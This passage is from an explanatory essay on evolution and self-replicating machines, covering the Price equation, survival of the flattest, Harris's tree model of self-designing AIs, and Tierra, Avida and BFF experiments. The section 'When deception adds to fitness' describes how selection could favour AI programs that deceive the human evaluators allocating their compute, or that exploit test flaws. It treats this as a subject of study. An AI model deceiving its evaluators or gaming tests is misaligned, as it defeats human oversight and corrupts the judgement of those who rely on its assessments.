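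They also report measurements of how often single mutations arise. The haemoglobin S mutation protects people with one copy against malaria and gives people with two copies sickle-cell anaemia. It arises anew more often in sub-Saharan Africans, whose ancestors lived with malaria for many generations, than in northern Europeans. It also arises more often in the gene where it protects than in a related gene where it doesn't. A mutation in the *APOL1* gene that protects against the most common form of human African sleeping sickness showed a similar pattern.

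These findings are intriguing, but they cover only two mutations, both already famous examples of adaptation. A mutation that arises often in one gene is more likely to become an adaptation there, so the difference between the two haemoglobin genes might be a cause of the adaptation rather than a result of it. This does not explain the difference between Africans and Europeans, but populations also differ in the DNA around a gene and in other ways that affect mutation, so a difference at one site can arise without any connection to malaria.

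Vasylenko and Livnat's 2026 simulation tests whether such a process is possible in principle. Each artificial genome is a string of up to 2,400 ones and zeros, and its fitness is the share of several thousand conditions that it meets. A condition might require that gene 4 is on, gene 9 is off or gene 20 is on. In the conventional version, the fittest genomes leave copies with one to five random changes. In the other version, a simple neural network learns which settings tend to occur together among the survivors and produces the next generation from those patterns. The network never receives the conditions or the fitness scores, so it learns about the environment only from which genomes survive.

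The random version improved faster for the first few generations, but the network's populations then overtook it, and their lead was larger on larger problems. When Vasylenko and Livnat stopped the network from learning connections between genes, its populations did much worse. This result supports their claim that mutation could be nonrandom without being Lamarckian. But it does not show that mutation in organisms works this way, because the network pools the genomes of all the survivors, which they concede is unrealistic.

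### How blind mutations produce workable bodies

The effects of mutation on the body need not be haphazard, even if nearly all mutation is blind. A mutation changes DNA, and its effect on the body depends on how the embryo develops. Development turns many blind changes into bodies that still work, which Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart call "facilitated variation".

In Drexler's example, a leg bone grows longer and the surrounding tissues grow to fit it. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes the mechanism. The genome does not specify the position of every muscle and nerve. At first the developing limb contains only the precursors of bone and skin, and the other tissues form around them in response to their signals. Embryos also make more nerve connections than they need and later prune the weaker ones.

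Development also lets a small genetic change reuse a complicated structure. Some genes control many others. When biologists switched on the controls for eye development in a fruit fly's wing, eye-like structures grew there. One change can therefore start a whole programme of development, so evolution does not have to build every structure again from its smallest parts.

Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg emphasised in 1996 that it also matters whether different traits are affected by separate genes. Suppose an animal has twenty traits and every mutation affects all of them at random. A mutation that improves the jaw will probably make something else worse. If the genes for the jaw mostly affect the jaw, the rest of the body can stay as it was. Wagner and Altenberg called this arrangement modularity. It makes a larger share of mutations improvements, without making any particular mutation more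 likely to occur.

Engineered designs tend to be brittle because they lack this flexibility. But selection can act only on bodies that development can build, so a developmental system also limits what evolution can produce by making some changes easy and others almost impossible.

### Whether evolvability can evolve

Natural selection may have produced this flexibility, but it is difficult to explain how, because selection cannot favour a trait for helping an organism's descendants adapt to an environment that does not yet exist. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, note that biologists disagree about whether selection can systematically improve long-term evolvability. The flexibility might be a by-product of selection for abilities that help the organism itself. An embryo whose blood vessels grow towards tissue that needs oxygen can cope with injury and irregular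 growth, and selection would favour that ability even if no mutation ever changed the shape of a limb.

Watson and colleagues suggest a comparison with learning. A student who has seen many examples can solve an unforeseen problem if it has the same underlying structure. Watson and Szathmáry developed the comparison in 2016, arguing that selection can act on the connections between genes much as learning acts on the connections in a neural network.

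Suppose a valley's climate alternates between wet and dry over many generations. Plants do best with large leaves and shallow roots in wet periods, and with small leaves and deep roots in dry ones. Each time the climate changes, plants in which one mutation alters both traits adapt sooner than plants that need two mutations. The plants that adapt sooner pass the link between the traits on to their descendants. After many alternations, a single random mutation usually produces a plant whose leaves and roots suit the same climate.

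If the valley then becomes drier than ever before, the link helps again, because the plants need even smaller leaves and deeper roots. If a new pest instead favours small leaves with shallow roots, the link hinders adaptation. Past selection can therefore improve evolvability without foresight, as long as new problems resemble old ones. How far this explains the flexibility of real organisms is uncertain.

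On this view, organisms' ability to evolve may depend less on the randomness of their mutations than on the developmental systems that the mutations act on. A designed machine inherits no such system, so if the engineers of the asteroid factory allowed copying errors in its plan, they would get random variation without the structure that makes it useful. They could try to design that structure by making parts that adjust to one another and keeping the effects of each instruction local. Otherwise, it would have to evolve in the factories, which would first need to survive a great many harmful errors.

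## What selection does when the variants are designed

Engineers who plan each new machine don't have to wait for a useful error, so their machines can improve from one generation to the next even if every machine leaves the same number of copies. Selection adds to this improvement when the better machines leave more copies. To find out whether design makes selection unimportant, we need to measure the two contributions separately, using an equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970.

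### The Price equation

Price's equation divides the change in a trait's average over one generation into two parts:

change in the average = selection term + transmission term

The selection term is the change that occurs because parents with different values of the trait leave different numbers of offspring. The transmission term is the change that occurs because offspring differ from their own parents. In symbols:

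Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a parent's value of the trait, w is its number of offspring, and Δz is the average difference between its offspring's value and its own. A bar marks a population average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. E(wΔz) is the average of Δz across parents, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring. Yudkowsky's argument about nanodevices used only the covariance term.

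Frank (2012) explains in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* that the equation is exact for any population in which we can trace descendants to their ancestors. Its transmission term covers everything other than selection, so it includes both random mutation and deliberate redesign.

Suppose half the factories on an asteroid leave one copy each, the other half leave two, and the trait being measured is fitness. Average fitness is 1.5. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, 0.25, so the selection term is 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17. Counting the offspring gives the same increase, because the factories that leave two copies produce two-thirds of the new factories, which raises the average to 1.67 if copying is exact. Of the other two cases below, one assumes that random mutation lowers the fitness of offspring by 0.2 on average, and the other that engineers raise it by 0.3.

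| Source of the offspring | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | 0.17 | 0 | +0.17 |
| Random mutation | 0.17 | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Design | 0.17 | +0.30 | +0.47 |

Selection contributes 0.17 in every case. Design adds to this, and would replace it only if it also made the two types leave the same number of copies.

Some critics dismiss the equation as a tautology. Frank accepts that it only rewrites the total change in another form, but values that form because it isolates selection. A more practical limit is that the equation describes one generation at a time. The variance and the effects of design may differ in the next generation, so predicting a population's long-term course also requires a model of the offspring each type produces.

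### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. On the usual reading, average fitness rises at a rate set by the variance in fitness. A variance is never negative, so average fitness never falls. The Price equation gives this result if the trait is fitness and the transmission term is zero:

Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

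With exact copying, average fitness on the asteroid rises from 1.5 to 1.67, 1.80 and 1.89 in successive generations. The increases shrink as the slower type becomes rare, and the average cannot pass 2 because exact copying never produces a fitter type. Average fitness is no longer guaranteed to rise once offspring differ from their parents on average. In the example, random mutation lowers average fitness slightly more than selection raises it, so the average falls even though the faster factories still leave twice as many copies as the slower ones.

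Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that Fisher's claim was narrower than the usual reading and covered only the part of the change in average fitness that natural selection causes. Fisher counted the rest, including the effect of changes in a creature's competitors, as change in the environment. Price concluded that when both parts are counted, average fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise.

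Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, give the example of birds that compete for territory. An aggressive bird wins more land and lays more eggs, so selection favours aggression. But once all the birds are more aggressive, each has as much land as before, and the average clutch is no larger. Factories that compete for ore might likewise design ever faster diggers without making any more copies of themselves.

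### When design works against selection

In living things, the transmission term is close to zero for most traits, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations mostly arise regardless of whether they are useful. Biologists can therefore usually take steady improvement as evidence of selection. Nettle (2020) argues in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that researchers who study culture cannot do the same, because people change what they learn in consistent directions.

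He illustrates the problem with three simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations. Each new singer learns from five singers in the previous generation.

- Singers with simpler songs attract more learners, who copy them without bias.
- Learners choose their teachers at random, but they forget details and fill the gaps with something more predictable.
- Singers with complex songs have more prestige and attract more learners, but the learners simplify what they hear.

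Songs become simpler in all three simulations, and the graphs look almost identical, even though selection favours simple songs in the first, is absent from the second and favours complex songs in the third. Improvement also occurs without selection in laboratory experiments where each participant passes material on to exactly one other person. Nobody has more cultural descendants than anybody else, but features such as regular grammar still emerge quite quickly.

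The singers who simplify prestigious songs show that transmission can overcome selection, and the same could happen with machines. Suppose half the asteroid factories spend 10% of their metal on solar panels for their owners and the other half spend 20%. Each factory leaves copies in proportion to the metal that remains. Selection alone lowers the average share spent on panels from 15% to about 14.7% in one generation. If every factory also designs its offspring to spend half a percentage point more than it does, the average rises to about 15.2% instead. Design can therefore keep machines useful to their owners even when selection favours the less useful ones, provided that all the machines change their offspring in the same direction.

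Nettle associates change through transmission with Lamarck and change through selection with Darwin. He would reserve "Darwinian" for processes in which selection plays a prominent part in producing good design. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction when they place AI development far from the paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. The Price equation could in principle measure that distance, but this would require clear lines of descent, which are hard to establish for systems that combine code and data from many predecessors.

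### Survival of the flattest

When mutation usually does harm, a population may settle where selection improves it as fast as mutation degrades it. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this as a balance between selective improvement and transmission decay. The design that copies itself fastest does not always win under these conditions.

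Suppose one factory design makes ten copies per decade, but any error in a copied plan stops the new factory from reproducing. Another makes six copies, but four errors in five do no harm. If copied plans contain 0.1 errors on average, the faster design leaves about 9.0 working copies and the slower one 5.9. If they contain one error on average, the faster design leaves 3.7 working copies and the slower one 4.9, so the slower design takes over. The two designs leave equal numbers of working copies at an average of about 0.64 errors per plan.

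Biologists call this effect "survival of the flattest". They picture a landscape in which similar designs lie close together and fitter designs stand higher. Mutation scatters offspring around their parents, so a parent on a tall, narrow peak has most of its offspring on low ground, while a parent on a lower but broader hill has most of its offspring near the top.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) reports an experiment with digital organisms, which are self-copying programs that mutate and compete. The experimenters raised two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the most common program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the most common one from the high-mutation population. The experimenters then had the two programs in each of these pairs compete at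 a range of mutation rates. In all 12 pairs, the slower program won once the rate was high enough, because mutations harmed it less.

The result is consistent with natural selection. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* treats robustness to mutation as a component of fitness, alongside copying speed. Machines can also evolve this robustness during an experiment. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, networks copied themselves with frequent errors, and lethal mutations became less common over time.

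A brittle engineered design, like those Drexler described, sits on a narrow fitness peak. It can do very well while copying is nearly exact, and a population with reliable checksums would face little pressure to become more robust. If the checks failed often, a slower design that tolerated errors might replace it. Simulations in *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* suggest that populations could also stay on a high, narrow peak if each gene affected fewer traits and genes interacted less. This resembles the modularity that Wagner and Altenberg described.

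The number of copies a machine leaves is therefore a poor guide to its long-term success when the copies differ from it. This matters especially for machines that design their successors, because a machine may be excellent at its job but poor at designing other machines.

### Harris's tree of programs

In the standard biological model, lineages mutate back and forth among a limited number of genotypes, and the population settles into a stable mixture of them. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris replaces this model with an infinite tree of programs. An AI that designs its successor may change almost everything at once. The number of different programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a lineage is very unlikely to return to an earlier design.

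Each program in the tree has one or more possible successors, and no program appears twice. The probability of each successor depends only on the parent program. Humans determine each program's fitness, which is the amount of computing capacity they give to its descendants. In each generation, Harris multiplies the amount of every program by its fitness and divides the result among its successors according to their probabilities. This is a form of domestication, since humans control only whether to run the successors a program proposes.

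Average fitness need not rise in this model. Suppose every program has only one possible successor, half as fit as itself. Average fitness falls from 1 to 1/2, then to 1/4, and so on towards zero. Selection cannot slow the decline because each generation contains only one kind of program. An intelligent designer would presumably not keep making its successors worse, although a temporary decline might be needed to reach something better. Harris assumes only that design moves in one direction through the tree, not that it improves anything.

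### The lineage exponent

To work out which programs succeed in the long run, Harris defines a "lineage exponent". If a lineage starts with one unit of program n, and Zₙ(s) is the total amount of its descendants after s generations, the lineage exponent is the value that Zₙ(s)^(1/s) approaches as s grows. It is the geometric mean of the lineage's growth factors per generation. For example, a lineage that alternates between staying level and quadrupling has an exponent of 2.

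Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After ten generations, A's lineage is still 3 units, while B's has grown to 512. B's lineage takes over even though A was fitter, because B has an exponent of 2 and A has an exponent of 1.

A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes all of the descendant's own descendants. In some trees the average growth factor never settles to a limit, so the exponent does not exist. When all the exponents exist, any lineage with a smaller exponent than the first program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

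Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and the other less fit by the same amount. The first program has fitness 1, and its successors have 1.5 and 0.5. The next step is half as large, so the 1.5 program has successors with 1.75 and 1.25, and the 0.5 program has successors with 0.75 and 0.25. Because the steps keep halving, fitness stays between 0 and 2.

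Successors in this tree are no better than their parents on average, so the transmission term is zero and any rise in average fitness comes from selection. The average is still 1 after one generation, because there was only one program to select from. It rises to 1.25 after the second generation and 1.45 after the third.

A program's exponent in this tree equals the upper limit of its descendants' fitness. The limit is 2 for the 1.5 program and 1 for the 0.5 program, so the lineage of the 0.5 program dies out. The 1.25 program is fitter than the first program, but its descendants can never exceed 1.5, so its lineage dies out too. The same happens to every lineage that starts with a downward step, even one taken after many improvements. Only programs whose lineage has improved at every step leave descendants with a lasting share of the population. Average fitness approaches 2, but no program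 reaches it.

### Conditions for reaching the best fitness

Harris proves that average fitness converges to the best reachable value if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of leaving a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and produces only further locked copies.

Suppose η is 1%. Whenever a better program appears, at least 1% of its offspring are locked, and their descendants keep the better program's fitness even if all its other successors are worse. A locked line with fitness 1.9 eventually outgrows every line with lower fitness, and the next improvement starts a line that outgrows this one. Eventually, almost the whole population consists of locked copies, which design nothing new. In Harris's model, exact copying therefore preserves the improvements that design produces, much as it does among the identical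 asteroid factories.

If every program has at least a 1% chance of producing a successor as fit as itself, but that successor isn't locked, average fitness may keep rising and falling. Harris can guarantee only that its long-run geometric mean is at least 1% of the best value.

Locking is also not enough if fitness has no upper bound. A new program may be so much fitter than its predecessors that its offspring far outnumber theirs, even though most of those offspring may be unfit. If this keeps happening, unfit programs will repeatedly make up a large part of the population.

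### When deception adds to fitness

A population with the highest possible fitness may still be bad for humans, because fitness in the model is only the computing capacity that humans give to programs. Harris considers the case where some programs deceive the people who judge them. He treats fitness as the sum of a part due to genuine ability and a part due to deception, and assumes that the two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely to design an able successor.

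If fitness is bounded and the locking condition holds, ability and deception both converge to their highest reachable values. If ability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, average fitness approaches 12, which an honest program cannot reach. Selection favours deception here, even though ability contributes far more, because a program can maximise both. If deception took resources away from useful work, the best combination might include less deception.

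The result also requires that deception increase fitness on balance. If evaluators catch deceivers so often that deception lowers fitness, the theorem implies that honest programs outcompete deceptive ones. The theorem therefore cannot settle the disagreement between Boudry and Hendrycks over whether deception increases fitness, which depends on how well evaluators detect it.

Harris suggests allocating computing capacity by objective performance on a well-defined task rather than by human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators, but programs could still gain by exploiting flaws in the test. Convergence does not rule out a catastrophe either. The share of unfit programs may shrink towards zero, but a single one could be enough if it did unlimited harm.

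### What design leaves to selection

Harris omits much that would affect real AI systems. His programs do not communicate, form coalitions or change their designs in response to rivals or people. Each program's fitness is fixed whatever the others do, so nothing like the competition among Frank and Slatkin's birds can occur. Programs also cannot merge their code, although Boudry and Friederich regard the mixing of lineages as an important feature of AI. The theorems describe what happens after unlimited generations and do not estimate how many a population would need to approach that outcome.

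Even so, the model shows that design need not end evolution. Selection continues without blind mutation as long as some machine designs are copied more than others and successors inherit the differences. In the definition of recursive self-design in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), an AI-driven process proposes the changes, and test results influence which descendants survive to become parents. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) likewise describes many current self-improving systems as involving selection and inheritance.

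Careful planners can lose to rivals whose successors copy faster, and the gap can grow quickly. Suppose two equally large lineages of asteroid factories design their successors differently. In the first, every successor uses half its metal for solar panels, and in the second, a tenth. If each factory leaves copies in proportion to its remaining metal, the second lineage outnumbers the first by about 357 to one after ten generations. The owners could reverse the outcome by denying ore to factories that use too little metal for panels.

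## What happened when random variation was built into programs and robots

Harris's programs exist only as points on a mathematical tree. Since about 1990, biologists and computer scientists have run populations of working programs that copy themselves with random errors. Nobody designs the changes, so these experiments test what random variation and selection can produce.

An early attempt suffered from the brittleness Drexler described. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes how Steen Rasmussen added mutation to Core War, a game in which programs fight over a computer's memory. Some interesting evolution followed, but mutation made so many programs unstable that the system was no use for experiments. A year later the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer with a language designed for evolution.

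### Tierra's ancestor

In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes processor time as Tierra's energy and memory as its raw material. He wrote one self-copying program of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor, and placed it in an otherwise empty memory with room for several hundred copies. The ancestor finds its two ends and calculates its length. It then claims a free block of memory that size, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, releases the copy as a separate program and starts again. When memory fills up, the system deletes programs, usually the oldest.

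Von Neumann's automaton has a body and a separate description of that body. In Tierra, one string of instructions serves as both, because the processor runs it and the copying loop duplicates it.

Errors entered in two main ways. The system flipped a random bit in memory about once for every 10,000 instructions it ran, much as cosmic rays might. It also flipped a bit in about one of every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions a program copied, so copying alone introduced an error in 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring.

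Ray set no goal for the programs, but a short program takes less time to copy, so selection favoured shorter ones. The smallest that could still copy itself had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's magazine, the Messenger. It was only 3.6 times shorter, so it must also have copied itself more efficiently. Some programs evolved to copy three instructions on each pass through the copying loop instead of one, so they spent less time checking whether the loop had finished. Programmers also use this technique, but Ray had not put it in the ancestor.

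The programs shrank fastest when mutation affected about one individual in four per generation. At higher rates the whole community sometimes died out, much as heredity collapses when the mutation rate exceeds Eigen's threshold.

### Parasites and resistance

Forty-eight of the ancestor's 80 instructions do nothing when the processor runs them. Ray (1995) explains that they form groups of four, which mark twelve places in the program. To run its copying routine, the ancestor searches nearby memory for the pattern that marks the routine. Tierra stops a program from writing over its neighbours, but lets it read and run their instructions. A program without a copying routine can therefore use a neighbour's.

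A single error can produce such a program. If it turns the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program, the program measures itself as 45 instructions long and leaves the rest out of its offspring. The short offspring cannot reproduce alone, but they multiply quickly beside an intact neighbour because they have little more than half as much to copy. Ray called them parasites. They compete with their hosts for memory but don't damage them directly, and they decline when hosts become scarce.

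Some programs of 79 instructions later evolved resistance to parasites. To test this, Ray placed one 45-instruction parasite between two resistant programs. The parasite multiplied a little and then disappeared, whereas parasites of the same kind lived alongside the ancestor indefinitely. Later, a 51-instruction parasite appeared that could exploit the resistant hosts.

Other programs, the hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, the parasite's processor copied the hyper-parasite.

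A weakness in Drexler's argument is that a replicator may benefit from losing a part, as the parasites did. An asteroid factory with no smelter could also thrive if its neighbours' smelters accepted its ore.

### Why Tierra's programs survived their errors

Ordinary machine code refers to memory locations by number. If an error inserts an instruction near the start of a program, everything after it shifts by one, and a jump to instruction 412 lands in the wrong place. Ray's markers move with the code around them, so a jump to a marker still works. Every pattern of bits in Tierra is also a valid instruction, so a flipped bit still produces something the processor can run. Programs cannot overwrite one another, which limits the harm a faulty one can do.

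Tierra therefore supports Drexler's claim that conventional designs are brittle, but it also shows that a designer can avoid this brittleness. Random errors became productive after Ray built a language that tolerated them. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that evolution in such a language should be able to reach any level of complexity, because similar sets of instructions can carry out any computation. But most of his programs became shorter by losing instructions, which is easier than building something complicated out of them.

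### The hardest function in Avida

Selection can favor more complicated programs in Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown created in 1993. A program gets extra processor time, and so reproduces faster, if it performs certain calculations on numbers it reads from its surroundings. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to find out how random errors could build a function that needs many instructions working together.

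The experimenters rewarded programs for performing nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and gives a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, *nand*, which gives a 0 if both bits are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five uses of *nand*, coordinated with other instructions that move the numbers around. The shortest program the experimenters could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

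Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen of the instructions did the copying and the other 35 were blanks. The system replaced one copied instruction in 400 with another chosen at random, and each new program also had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. Offspring of a 50-instruction program therefore averaged 0.225 mutations each. The two easiest functions each doubled a program's processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

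After about 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's speed, 23 of the 50 populations rewarded for every function had evolved EQU. Another 50 populations were rewarded only for EQU, and none of them evolved it, even though they produced an average of about 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million in the first group.

In principle, 16 mutations could have turned the ancestor into a 19-instruction program that performed EQU, because three of the instructions were already there. A given instruction changes into another particular one about once in 10,000 copies, so a particular set of 16 replacements would occur together about once in 10⁶⁴. A factory faces the same difficulty when a wider pipe needs ten matching changes.

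The successful populations had already accumulated most of the necessary instructions for other purposes, so they didn't need such a coincidence. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. The final step was a single mutation in 19 of the 23 successful populations and a double mutation in the other four. No particular simpler function was essential. The experimenters stopped rewarding one or two simpler functions in each of 360 further populations, and 124 still evolved EQU.

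Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they rigged the experiment by choosing a function that builds on simpler useful ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and that the populations without them failed, as the theory predicts. This is a good answer about the theory, but it doesn't show how often a real machine's design has useful intermediate versions. Drexler's argument is strongest for designs that have none.

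### Harmful mutations on the way to EQU

In the population that the experimenters examined in detail, the line of programs that led to EQU changed 111 times, including the change that produced EQU, and 18 of those changes reduced fitness. Most of these did little harm, but the one just before EQU destroyed the simple function NAND and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried the resulting genome, and an offspring of one of them had the mutation that produced EQU.

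Lenski and colleagues tested whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation by reversing it in the first program that performed EQU. The program could no longer perform EQU. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, a harmful mutation came immediately before the decisive one, and in three of those five, EQU depended on the harmful mutation.

If engineers had discarded every version that performed worse than its predecessor, they would have closed off those three routes, although other routes might still have led to EQU. Engineers who foresaw the result could have made both changes at once. Random mutation succeeded without foresight because a few unfit programs survived long enough to mutate again.

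Avida falls between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios. The experimenters decide which calculations earn processor time, as a breeder decides which traits to favour. But nobody picks individual variants, and the programs make their own copies. Tierra is nearer to the ecosystem scenario because Ray rewarded only copying.

### Networks that make their own errors

In both Tierra and Avida, the experimenter sets how often copying errors occur. Boaz Shvartzman and Yoav Ram wanted errors to come from the replicator itself, and *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes how they did this.

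Shvartzman and Ram ran 1,000 neural networks for 6,000 generations, or about 73 days of computing at 17.5 minutes per generation. Each network has a 100-bit description, which a separate network decodes into a short program that specifies its layers and training settings. The network then trains to recognise handwritten digits and to reproduce strings of 100 bits. After training, it copies its own description, and any copying mistakes become mutations in its offspring. Networks that recognise digits more accurately have more offspring.

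The description also sets how much of the training goes to digits and how much to copying, so the error rate itself can evolve. The networks averaged between two and seven errors per copy in the first 15 generations and 0.04 in the last 500 generations.

A mutation in generation 805 illustrates why accurate copying spread. It moved one layer of a network from the copying task to the digit task. The network's accuracy on digits rose from 93% to 96%, but its copying errors rose from fewer than 0.02 to 5.5 per copy, and only about 6% of its offspring worked. One surviving offspring had six further mutations, which together moved the layer back.

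Selection favours accurate copying in this way only while errors hinder replication more than the work of preventing them does. It would not restore a lost checksum in the asteroid factories, where skipping the check helps replication more than the rare errors harm it.

The networks made more than twice as many copying errors when they were given random images instead of digits. Unfamiliar input therefore acted as an unplanned mutagen. Shvartzman and Ram had, however, deliberately built in tolerance of errors by exposing the decoding network to random variation in the bits during training, so that a slightly altered description would usually still produce a working program. They expected that without this training most mutants would fail to run at all.

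### Self-copying programs that nobody wrote

Unlike these populations, which all began with a replicator that people had made, the one in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began without any. The researchers filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, and set no goal or reward. The programming language has ten instructions, including two that copy a single byte from one place to another. Most other byte values do nothing. The computer repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the result and separates them again. Programs can write over themselves and each other, so a run often changes both.

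For a long time, little happened. Then, in some runs, a program appeared that copied itself over whatever program it met, and its copies soon filled the memory. This happened within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs with a background mutation rate of 0.024%. It happened about as often when the experimenters switched background mutation off. In another set of runs, they also fixed the sequence of pairings in advance, so that no new randomness entered after the start, and self-copying programs still took over in about half of them.

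Replicators that happened to be among the starting programs could not explain many of these cases. When a hand-written replicator was planted at the start, it took over by round 128 in 22% of runs. Without one, replicators had taken over by then in only three of 1,000 runs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified one another.

The runs without background mutation show that a population can do without a steady supply of errors from outside, but these runs still involved random variation. The starting bytes were random, and programs overwrote one another regardless of whether the result would copy itself. These changes were as undirected as copying errors, although the programs themselves made them.

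### Mutation against interaction

In July 2026, members of the same Google team withdrew part of the earlier conclusion. The 2024 experiments detected a replicator only after it took over, so they could not separate its appearance from its spread. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) wrote a direct test for replicators in *BFF*. It runs a program against random strings for five generations in several separate lines and checks whether at least 48 of the 64 bytes remain stable. They then measured the average number of programs they had to test before finding the first replicator.

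| Where the programs came from | Programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Programs modifying one another | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that interacting programs wrote | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Each program is 64 bytes long, so the value 64 can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart, which makes a complete copy easier.

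Drawing a whole new program each time changes far more bytes than an interaction does, so Knierim and colleagues also tried gradual mutation. When one byte in 200 changed per round, a replicator appeared after 1.9 million programs with the best mixture of bytes, still fewer than with interaction. At the same mutation rate, it took 950 million programs when all byte values were equally likely.

Plain random mutation was therefore much worse than interaction, and became better only after people adjusted it using what they knew about the language. Each mutation was still random in the sense that nobody chose it for a particular program, but the experimenters designed the mixture of bytes, making some more common because they expected them to help.

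Replicators still had to interact with other programs to spread, because they spread by writing their copies over those programs. When Knierim and colleagues blocked interactions that joined pieces of code in complicated ways, replicators appeared anyway but did not take over.

### How much the language matters

John Koza had earlier used random search to find self-copying programs in the language Lisp, then improved them by artificial evolution, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025). How easily such programs appear depends heavily on the language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and saw no replicator after billions of runs. The shortest replicator they could write by hand took 60 bytes. They devised a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but still none appeared. Hand-written replicators spread readily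 in both languages, so the difficulty was in getting the first one.

The Z80, a commercial microprocessor from the 1970s, gave the opposite result. Nobody designed its instructions for evolution, yet replicators arose among random programs of only 16 bytes. The first ones copied themselves a little at a time through the part of memory that the chip uses for temporary storage. They were later displaced by replicators that used the chip's built-in command for copying a whole block of memory.

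A specially tolerant language is therefore not always necessary, at least for replicators of a few bytes. But the experimenters did make the programs' surroundings tolerate some errors. If a program tried to reach an address outside its own memory and its partner's, the address wrapped round to one inside, so the program could not crash that way. An asteroid factory with a plan of 10¹⁰ bits has no such protection, and it is much further from anything that could arise by accident.

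### Robots that exchange their settings

Physical machines cannot go through thousands of generations overnight, so in the first experiments with robots, only the control programs reproduced. Around 2000, Richard Watson, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack tested this idea on eight small robots that had to find a light. Each robot broadcast mutated fragments of its control settings, and did so more often if it had been successful. Robots that were doing badly were more likely to overwrite their own settings with the fragments they received. The evolved settings outperformed a controller the experimenters had designed by hand.

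They called this embodied evolution because it took place in the robots themselves, with no central computer to choose the parents. The eight robots' bodies stayed the same. Nicolas Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier later left out the reward as well. Their robots passed on control settings whenever they met, so settings spread if they kept a robot working and brought it near others. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, cites their work as an example of evolution driven by the environment, so it is a small version of the ecosystem scenario.

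### Breeding bodies

The computer scientist Gusz Eiben and his colleagues want robots' bodies to evolve too. They argue that engineers should design a robot directly when they understand its task and surroundings, but may do better to breed one when they don't. Engineers may not know what shape of robot would move best through the wreckage of a nuclear reactor or over the surface of a distant planet, but to breed one they only need to recognise which robots do well there.

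In 2016 Eiben's group in Amsterdam presented what it called a robot baby. Two robots combined their descriptions by radio, and the group 3D-printed parts for the offspring and assembled it by hand. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, in which Eiben worked with groups in York, Edinburgh and Bristol, set out to automate the assembly. A printer makes a plastic body to fit the offspring's description, and a robot arm attaches ready-made wheels, joints, sensors and a computer. The new robot practises controlling its body, and if it performs well enough, its description becomes available for breeding.

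The robots in this scheme supply little more than descriptions. Von Neumann's constructor and copier are in the fabricator and its computer, and people stock the fabricator with components and repair it when it fails. Because reproduction depends on one place, people also have an obvious way to stop it. Butler's clover is a fair comparison, since the robots have a reproductive system but don't carry it with them.

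### What robot evolution has achieved

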